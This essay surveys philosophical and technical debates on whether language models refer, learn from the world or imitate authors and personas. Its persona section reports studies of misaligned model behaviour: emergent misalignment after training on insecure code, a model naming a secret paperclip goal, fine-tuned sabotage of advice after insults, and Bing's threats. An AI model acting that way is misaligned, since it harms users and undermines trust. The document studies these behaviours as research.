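Another reply is that nothing inside a speaker's head has to fix what a word refers to. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of use, in which someone names a person and others pass the name on. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had found first, but they are still talking about Peano when they use his name. Hilary Putnam similarly argued that people who can't tell an elm from a beech can use "elm" correctly because their community includes experts who know the difference.

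Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this to models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* summarises their position, a model's inputs are strings with "natural histories of referential use" rather than bare strings. The octopus's "coconut" would then refer to coconuts, because the octopus got the word from two people who used it for coconuts. This also resolves the mirror problem, because a model's "left" means left if the people who wrote its training text used it that way.

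A long history of use may not be enough to make a program's words refer to things. A program that draws words at random from a newspaper also produces words with such a history, but few people would say that it refers to the prime minister when it prints the prime minister's name. Kripke also required that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition and starts a new chain of use.

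Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* (2025) that models lack the intentions needed for their outputs to have meaning. The same expression can mean different things on different occasions, and the speaker's intention determines which. Models lack such intentions, they argue, partly because training on text gives a model no information about the things words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that last claim. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a position in between, in which models have access to the results of human grounding but "inheritance is not possession".

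### States with the job of tracking the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that a model's internal states can be about things in their own right. Drawing on theories of how animals' brains represent their surroundings, they set two conditions for a state to be about something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long causal chain. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information was useful. This gives the state a function, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. The second condition also explains how a state can be wrong, since something with a function can fail to perform it.

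Text meets the first condition indirectly, because people observed things and wrote about them. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. In a 2026 restatement for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that models are substantially different from animals because they depend entirely on what others have observed.

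Their main argument for the second condition is based on post-training. If human raters prefer accurate answers about uranium, training strengthens the internal states that helped produce those answers. If those states helped because they carried information about uranium, they now have the function of carrying it. The model may still hallucinate, but its hallucinations now count as failures of that function. Their more tentative argument is that pretraining can also give internal states this kind of function in narrow areas like board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict the next move.

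*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026) disputes this argument by comparing language models with frogs. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so the frog's own contact with flies shaped its fly-detecting states. A language model gets a score based on a rater's opinion of some text. The rater has contact with the world, but Cojocariu argues that the model has it only indirectly, through the rater.

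*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes that a pretrained model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs. Suppose raters judge 1,000 statements and are wrong about 50. Training on their judgements would favour a model whose states track the raters' beliefs over one whose states track the facts, because only the second would be marked wrong on those 50 statements.

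This is a strong objection to the argument from human feedback, but not all post-training uses human feedback. In some reinforcement learning, a program does the scoring, so no rater's belief affects the result and the second condition looks much easier to meet. But a program can't check most statements about uranium, so this answer covers only part of what models talk about.

Cojocariu also imagines settlers taking a model trained on Earth to Mars, where going outside without protection is deadly. Cojocariu predicts that the model will keep suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. This seems unlikely if the settlers tell the model where they are, because people on Earth have written plenty about Mars. The example would work better with a change on Mars that nobody had written about or mentioned to the model.

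Two readers of the blog post raised different kinds of objections. One wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree, because they claim only that models' states refer to things, not that models understand anything. The other asked how a model differs from a simple automatic controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, since engineers also adjust the controller until it works. This objection is harder to answer because the two conditions seem to give the controller a modest kind of reference too, and some people will take that as a reason to reject the conditions.

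*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts the approach but finds its idea of reference too simple. Linking one word to one thing doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. To do that, the model has to select from many associated facts and uses according to context. The resulting reference would be derivative and mediated by language, and would not amount to human understanding.

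### What behaviour can refute

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic failed within the year. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 a few worked examples followed by two-digit addition problems, and it solved all of them. GPT-3 was a base model trained only on text, the kind of system the prediction was about.

The predictions about the catapult and the bear have fared little better. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often give plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. Today's assistants are a less clean test than GPT-3, because many have also learned from images and reinforcement. They have also read far more than two islanders' messages, including much about rope, levers and bears. A plausible catapult design might still not throw a coconut, so a proper test would involve building it.

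| Claim | Could behaviour refute it? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| A pure text predictor can't do simple addition | Yes | GPT-3 refuted it in 2020 |
| A text-trained system can't respond sensibly about objects it has never perceived | Yes | Current models often do, though a sensible reply may not work in practice |
| Predicting text teaches nothing about entailment | Yes | Models do better than chance |
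| Fine-tuned states track what people believe, not what is true | Partly, in cases where the raters are wrong | Open |
| Words without a speaker's intentions mean nothing | No, though behaviour may be evidence of intentions | Depends on one's theory of meaning |
| Symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning of their own | No | Depends on one's theory of meaning |

When Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the octopus story, they allow that the islanders might never notice the switch. People who have the intuition that the octopus means nothing by its messages can then keep it without expecting the octopus to fail. Defenders of the sceptical view have also moved away from relying on such failures. Cojocariu argues that no linguistic test could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that even a rich world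 model is "a representation without a practice", whose significance depends entirely on the people who interpret and use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can often infer what is implied, for example that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be well regarded, and that the field "remains deeply divided" over whether this counts as understanding.

This position protects the sceptical view from counterexamples, but it also undermines evidence that sceptics often cite. If no success could show that a model's words have meaning, then hallucinations and silly mistakes can't show that they lack it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies that current models have met the conditions for representing the world, but argues that a system can have world-relevant competence, including understanding, without meeting them. A model could then understand how to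 fight off a bear even if none of its internal states referred to bears.

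## The view that imitating people is not learning from the world

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award for it, thinks that learning consists of trying things and finding out what happens, and that language models don't do this. For example, a castaway with good instructions for a coconut catapult still has to fire it to find out whether it works. Sutton's objection doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. Even if a model meant exactly what people mean by "catapult", in his view it would have learned only what people write about catapults.

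### Sutton's case

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. The people who wrote its training text had world models, but Sutton denies that mimicking them amounts to building one.

Sutton also argues that without a goal there is no ground truth, and so no way to tell whether an output was right. Someone who predicts that a kettle will boil within three minutes can check by watching it. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test the advice it started with. In a conversation, according to Sutton, a language model gets no signal that it should have said something else. When Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton replied that predicting tokens does not influence them.

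Patel pointed out that a chatbot will predict a user's next message if asked. Sutton answered that this isn't a prediction in any substantive sense, because an unexpected reply from the user won't change the model. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 conversation *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complained that "the weights never change" while a model is talking to people. By then he had left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with Javed, a former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes Oak Lab's aim as an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

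Sutton and Javed think an agent has to keep learning because the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. They call this the big world hypothesis. Nobody can teach a system everything in advance, so it has to learn about the part of the world it ends up in, such as the habits of a particular client. Sutton and Javed think text written by models won't solve this, because people still have to decide what to generate. Javed's example is a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. Someone would have to work out how such a drone should fly before anyone could generate suitable training data for it.

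The point about surprise holds for a model's weights but not for its behaviour. A user who writes "no, the blue kettle" changes what the model predicts next, and Javed accepts that context changes a model's state. Javed also mentions that the weights are not always frozen, since the coding company Cursor updates its autocomplete model on large batches of data from its users. Updating a model on one example at a time tends to damage what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved by giving each weight its own learning rate and continually adding new random units to the network. If he is right, frozen weights are a limitation of current engineering, and a model could keep learning after release while still learning only by predicting text.

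The argument about ground truth applies better to base models than to finished assistants. Pretraining checks a model only against the text, but reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked adds a goal. Sutton answered in the interview that mathematics is a special case. The consequences of a mathematical step follow from known rules, so finding a proof resembles planning, whereas the consequences of an action in the physical world have to be learned.

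Sutton's own idea of a world model may leave more room for learning from text than it first appears. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports a July 2026 talk in which Sutton dismissed low-level physics simulators as too narrow an idea of a world model. He said a proper one should answer questions like "if I take this job, will I be happy?" People have written an enormous amount about jobs they took and how they felt afterwards, so text is quite a good record of regret, even though it is a poor record of physical details like friction. But it can't show how a particular job will suit a particular person, which is the sort of thing the big world hypothesis is about.

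### Predicting the other speaker

Sutton told Patel that language models don't predict what a person will say in response to them. This is wrong as a description of pretraining. Forum threads, interviews and film scripts contain both sides of a conversation, and a base model learns to predict both. For example, it has to predict the reply to "I crashed your car". Zhu's argument about recorded actions and observations implies that this teaches the model something about the consequences of saying things.

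Sutton has a better case against assistants. Fine-tuning usually leaves the user's words out of the loss, so it gives the model little practice at predicting how people respond to it. A base model has practiced predicting people's responses, but those were responses to other people, who had their own reasons for saying what they said.

### Learning from streams of experience

David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, worked on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton instead propose agents that would learn from one long stream of experience, so that something learned in March still helps in November. The agents would act through software, sensors and machines as well as through conversation. Their rewards would come from what happened after they acted, and they would plan with a learned model of the consequences of their actions.

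A health assistant, for instance, might track someone's sleep and heart rate for months. Before recommending a gym or a podcast, it would predict how the recommendation would affect those measurements, and afterwards it would use the actual measurements to correct its predictions.

The proposal about rewards is the most developed. In ordinary preference tuning, a person reads a cake recipe and judges whether it looks good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and argue that it limits the agent, which can't discover a better recipe if the judge doesn't appreciate it. They would have someone bake the cake and report how it tasted, so that the human feedback is based on the result. For broader goals like "improve my fitness", a neural network would choose which measurements to reward, and the user's satisfaction would correct that choice over time. This correction seems necessary, because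 an agent that maximises one measurement can easily miss what the user wanted. For example, a language tutor rewarded for exam results might teach only what the exam tests.

Silver and Sutton also argue from the history of science that an agent that can't make hypotheses and run experiments would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each view by making hypotheses and running experiments. This history shows that somebody has to do experiments, but not that every discoverer has to. Einstein arrived at special relativity largely by reasoning about results that other people had published.

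In 2025 they wrote that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", and Sutton said in a July 2026 keynote that this approach had reached its limit (金, 2026, *强化学习之父*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). The 2025 claim looks weaker now, because OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which shows that pretraining has not stalled. However, a lower loss isn't the same as new knowledge, and some of the training text now comes from models.

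### Imitation as one-token reinforcement learning

Patel replied to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, arguing that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. The model guesses the token and gets a reward based on how well it guessed.

A short calculation supports this. Suppose a model picks a token at random from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the true token $x^*$, and 0 otherwise. The standard reinforcement learning update, averaged over the model's possible guesses, is

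$$p_\theta(x^*)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x^*)$$

while pretraining uses $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x^*)$. The two point in the same direction and differ only in size. If the model gave "kettle" a probability of 0.02, the reinforcement learning step is on average 50 times smaller, because the model would rarely guess "kettle" and find out that it was right. Pretraining shows it the answer every time.

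With episodes this short, however, the guess never affects what comes next. Patel is right that the two methods share an update rule, but the rule leaves out how an action affects the next state of the world, which is the part Sutton cares about.

Patel's practical argument is stronger. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a network with random weights would practically never write a working program. Pretraining gives it a starting point from which it sometimes succeeds. Patel grants that this starting point may be only a model of what humans say, but thinks the label doesn't matter if it helps the system learn from real results. AlphaGo first learned from human games, while its successor, AlphaZero, used none. AlphaZero was better, but both were superhuman, so starting with human games hadn't limited AlphaGo to human-level play.

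In 2025 Sutton rejected language models as a starting point, partly on the grounds that researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to get stuck with it. In the 2026 conversation Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, and Javed was happy for developers to pretrain as much as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. Patel concedes that current models lack continual learning, need far too much data and depend on an exhaustible supply of human text. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which research programme will succeed first.

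They also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton thinks imitation plays almost no part in basic animal learning, because nobody shows an infant which muscles to twitch. A child who hears "Paris" still has to discover how to make the sound. Patel countered with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills like Arctic seal hunting, which have too many steps for anyone to work out alone and which people learn by copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered such imitation a small addition to trial and error. His point about muscles is a good one about children, but it doesn't apply to language models, because their training text and their outputs both consist of tokens. A model can therefore copy its examples directly.

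### How small errors grow

An imitator learns from the situations its teacher got into, but once it acts alone, its own mistakes can lead it into situations the teacher never faced. A car trained on recordings of a careful driver who stayed in the middle of the lane has no examples of what to do if it drifts to the edge of a ditch.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

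$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's way of acting, $\pi$ is the imitator's, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the imitator acts differently from the expert in a situation the expert would reach. $T$ is squared because a mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can add cost at up to $T$ steps after it.

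With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, so the bound allows every step to go wrong. If one error didn't lead to others, the expected number of errors would be $T\varepsilon$, or 1. Tasks fall between the two, depending on how much a mistake raises the chance of later ones.

| Effect of a mistake | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Spoils only its own step | 1 |
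| Spoils later steps until another mistake cancels it | 29 |
| Spoils every later step | 37 |
| Upper bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for predicting sequences in which each output depends on the previous one. When the error rate is low, the total error in such cases does grow with $T^2\varepsilon$, so no proof could show slower growth than $T^2$ for every task.

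In their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, the imitator acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, those answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. The imitator then does worse than the expert by at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the imitator's own situations and $u$ is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over afterwards. If the action makes a car drift slightly, $u$ is small, but if it sends the car off a cliff, the expert's help comes too late and DAgger has no advantage.

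For years many researchers thought that learning from recordings alone made it unavoidable that an imitator's worst-case losses would grow with the square of a run's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this depends on how one trains and analyses the imitator. Their analysis uses the share of runs in which the imitator departs from the expert at any point, whereas the older one counts individual wrong steps. If the imitator departs from the expert in 1% of runs of 100 steps, it loses an average of at most one step per run, even if every departure ruins the entire run.

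They proved that training with log loss, the same loss that language models use, keeps the share of such runs low. The number of recorded runs it needs grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's network can represent the expert exactly, and the network uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, consulting the expert during training does not generally improve how the error grows with length.

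Language models meet the last condition because they use the same parameters at every step, but they don't meet the first, because people given the same opening sentence continue it in different ways. When the expert's choices vary, the amount of data needed can again grow with the square of the length, even for a learner that consults the expert. No model represents every author on the internet exactly either, and depending on how one measures the mismatch, its effect can again multiply with length. Foster and colleagues tried only one language task, closing brackets in the right order. The imitator did worse as the sequences got longer, which they attribute to the expert becoming more complicated.

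Compounding error is therefore a real risk for a model that writes long texts, but failure isn't inevitable and depends largely on whether the model can recover from its mistakes. Internet text includes people noticing their mistakes and starting again, and Patel describes reasoning models doing the same when they abandon one approach to a mathematical problem for another. A model that has learned when to write "wait, that's wrong" has learned something like how to recover.

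### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that arises when an expert knows something its imitator can't see, even if the imitator copies the expert perfectly.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator has learned from many such games, but now has to play without knowing where the prize is. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box that the player opens. The imitator starts with $P(\theta=1) = \tfrac12$. The expert opened each box half the time, so the imitator picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats its choice like any other event in the records, Bayes' rule gives

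$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so the imitator, having picked box 1, is now certain that it will win. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

To avoid it, the imitator must treat its choice as an intervention, meaning an action that it set without any knowledge of $\theta$. The notation for this is $do(a)$. The choice then says nothing about where the prize is, so its probability drops out of Bayes' rule:

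$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = P(\theta=1) = \tfrac12$$

The imitator correctly expects to find the prize half the time.

Opening the box settles the question in this game, but in longer tasks a delusion can survive contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also tried a game with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 at random and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, choosing machine 3 raises its belief that this is the best one from 0.20 to 0.60, and losing lowers it only to 0.33, which is still higher than before it played. If it treats the choice as an intervention and updates only on the loss, its belief drops to 0.08. In the paper's three runs of 20 rounds for each method, the imitator that counted its own choices as evidence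 settled on a wrong machine twice. The imitator that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

This makes Sutton's distinction precise. Predicting the outcome $o$ when other people take an action $a$ means estimating $P(o \mid a)$, while predicting the outcome of taking that action oneself means estimating $P(o \mid do(a))$. Doctors order scans for patients who worry them, so in written records a scan often precedes bad news. A model that ordered scans at random and interpreted its own orders the same way would expect bad news even for healthy people. Something similar can happen when a model writes a precise population figure for a village. People who give such figures have usually looked them up, so the model may continue the text as if it had looked up its own.

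But the example also shows how much an imitator can learn from records. It correctly learned that opening the box with the prize wins the prize. Its only error was to treat its own guess as a sign of the expert's knowledge.

The problem disappears if the imitator can see everything that the expert's choice depended on. If it is told where the prize is, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The problem becomes negligible if other observations reveal the hidden fact. For someone giving repair advice, a user's detailed description of the fault may be enough. Training can also remove the problem if the imitator makes its own choices and an expert then shows what they would have chosen. More recordings or a larger network won't help by themselves, and Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to learn the difference from recordings alone. Standard reinforcement learning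 avoids this mistake because it treats an agent's actions as choices rather than as evidence about anything hidden.

In a conversation, a model also has to distinguish its own words, which are interventions, from the user's, which are observations.

### Whether imitation has a ceiling

Chess provides the most direct test of whether a model that imitates people can outperform them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on the written moves of human games, without telling them the rules. The first model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

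The two models did this only at low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable outputs. Suppose that in one position, each player plays the good move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also plays the good move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Low temperature works like a majority vote, removing errors on which the players don't agree. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot.

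Zhang and colleagues also proved that without this adjustment a perfect imitator can't beat the best of its experts, because its behaviour is an average of theirs and an average can't exceed the highest value in it. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. But in real text, people who answer questions about boilers are more likely than average to be plumbers. A model that learns who writes about which topics could give more weight to the people who know them, and Zhang and colleagues allow that this might let it beat the best expert without a change of temperature.

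So a learner can become better than the people it imitates. It can combine their knowledge and filter out their individual mistakes, and as Yudkowsky argued, predicting them may take abilities that they lack. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of them share. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a low-temperature model makes it every time. The paper states that its result gives no evidence that a model could produce solutions beyond any human expert. It suggests that the third model may have failed because stronger players vary less in their moves, which leaves less noise to remove.

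Silver and Sutton's argument is most convincing here. AlphaZero found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by trying steps in a system that checks them. Programs like these can try a move no person would have made and keep it if it works. An imitator that gives the same move a probability near zero will hardly ever play it, and lowering the sampling temperature makes the move even less likely.

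## The view that models learn to imitate authors and characters

People write differently, so a model can predict a document better if it infers what sort of person wrote it. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms a rough, partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, which then influences the text the model produces. On this view, a base model has no opinions of its own but can continue the writing of people who do.

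### Inferring the author from the text

Suppose half the authors in a corpus are careful and half are careless. A careful author makes an error in a sentence with probability 0.1, and a careless one with probability 0.6. If the first sentence of a document contains an error, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{careless} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

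The chance that the next sentence also contains an error is then 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.1, or about 0.53.

| Sentences read so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance of an error in the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| One, with an error | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Two, both with errors | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| One, without an error | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Three, all without errors | 0.08 | 0.14 |

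A model that always predicts a 35% chance that a sentence contains an error has an average loss of 0.65 nats. Predicting separately for each of the two kinds of author would reduce the average loss to 0.50 nats. Pretraining therefore favours whatever helps a model distinguish them, even though nobody labels the authors.

When a model is writing, it can show the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which it treats its own chance mistake as evidence of a careless author and becomes more likely to make further mistakes. Andreas points out that a model isn't committed to any set of beliefs at the start and becomes committed to one as it generates text.

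Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without labels showing who wrote them. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a probe of the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first kind of author, 89% of what it wrote fitted that author. The network had learned which beliefs go together, even though it had no consistent set of beliefs itself.

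The closest example Andreas gives with real authors, who do not fall into three kinds, is a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and found that they could tell with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive from the value of a single unit. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas interprets the unit as representing something the reviewer intends to convey. It might equally represent the tone of the text, which would help the network with prediction whether or not anybody intended it.

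Models sometimes fail to imitate a coherent author. GPT-3 once wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then explained that she had always made it for them when they were a child. The grammar was fine, but no author with coherent beliefs would have written both statements.

### Simulators and role play

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed the term "simulator" for the model and "simulacra" for the characters it can generate. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) adopted these terms to describe chatbots without treating them as people. In this account, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals because the model is convincingly playing someone who has them, but the simulator itself has none.

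The simplest chatbot is a base model with a hidden script in front of the conversation. The script introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, which the model continues. The user's messages extend the script, so they can change the role the model plays. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages declaring love for one user and threatening others. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such behaviour to familiar stories about rejected lovers and rogue machines. They argue that a base model has no authentic voice, so these episodes don't reveal what the model is really like.

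The term "role play" misleadingly suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with twenty questions, a game in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot told to think of an object need not settle on one. It can give consistent answers and, when the user gives up, name any object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. Today's reasoning models can avoid changing the object by writing it down in hidden notes.

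Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they thought it unclear whether the description would still hold after reinforcement learning.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their view, the Assistant's traits explain much of what a chatbot does. They credit the idea to earlier writers and set out to name it and collect the evidence.

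Their theory predicts that training the Assistant on a reply will make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. The model infers the character from training examples, much as it infers from a text whether the author is careful or careless.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary programming requests with code that contained security holes. In unrelated conversations, the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. When the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not make the models broadly malicious. A programmer who adds security holes unasked probably has bad intentions, while one who writes them on request is being helpful. The difference in results is hard to explain if training only strengthens the habit of producing certain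 outputs, because the outputs are practically the same in both versions.

In another experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model applied what it had learned about the character and answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

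The behavioural evidence is more anecdotal. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, it gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged that goal. These cases show that text about humans and fictional AIs affects what assistants write. But people often write "our ancestors" when discussing evolution, so a model could produce the phrase without representing any character.

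Stronger evidence comes from inside the models. In versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned, Miles Wang and colleagues found an internal feature (a pattern of activity that represents something) that made the model behave worse when strengthened and better when suppressed. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps character types by recording a model's internal activity while it plays each one. The Assistant lies at one end of the map's main direction, close to helpful human professionals, and Marks and colleagues report that this direction already exists in base models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that directions for character traits, extracted early in a base model's pretraining, can still steer the finished Olmo 3 assistant.

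Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because current methods may be better at finding features inherited from pretraining than features that post-training built from scratch.

### Stories that change the Assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) both supports and challenges the theory. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Another model then chatted with the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 about topics like cooking and home safety. The Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the other model insulted it partway through, and in none when the other model stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice after an insult in 0.9% of conversations.

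In the training examples, a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote one. Someone who writes a good story about a saboteur is a good writer, so the simplest version of the theory predicts no sabotage. The experimenters accept that their results may conflict with the persona selection model.

In one set of stories from a further experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The Assistant mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, it talked about crows more often. This suggests that the model does represent the Assistant as one character among others, and that a new habit spreads to characters who resemble the one that has it. But training evidently does more than give the model information about which character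 the Assistant is.

### How much post-training adds

Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether anything besides the persona pursues goals. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, which has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. An intermediate view adds a simple router that chooses between personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to try different personas until one worked, even if none cared about engagement.

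In one of their experiments, a user offers the model two tasks and says that a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The user's message breaks off at "it came up", and the model has to predict the next word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, swapping which one went with heads. The model systematically favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

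Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicts the user's words as well as the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences and that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. A more mundane possibility is that training against harmful text lowers the probability of any word that leads towards it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

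Other observations count against a hidden agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, much as a base model would. A model with strong goals of its own might have shown some sign of them in the continuation.

The Assistant is thus privileged in at least two ways. Post-training trains the model to play this character, and some of the Assistant's preferences show up in text attributed to others. It is less clear that the Assistant is especially stable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant during a conversation with a simulated user in distress. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models on long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, though most of the transcripts it used were not the models' own. A single reminder largely restored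 the intended manner.

Post-training seems to do more than adjust the strength of a persona set in pretraining, contrary to the conclusion of *Tracing Persona Vectors*. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much a model's answers change when the prompt describes a different sort of person. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened this effect for 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three task types. If it had only adjusted the overall strength, all the effects would have moved in the same direction. The next stage, preference tuning, came much closer to doing that. The prompts asked for these personas, so the result applies only indirectly to the Assistant.

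Long reinforcement learning could weaken the theory further. AlphaZero learned to pursue goals without any human text, so its skill cannot have come from a persona. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse the characters they already have, because that is an easy way to do well in post-training. But they accept that much more reinforcement learning gives other kinds of agency more chance to develop. They had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, though this was an impression they had not tested by measurement.

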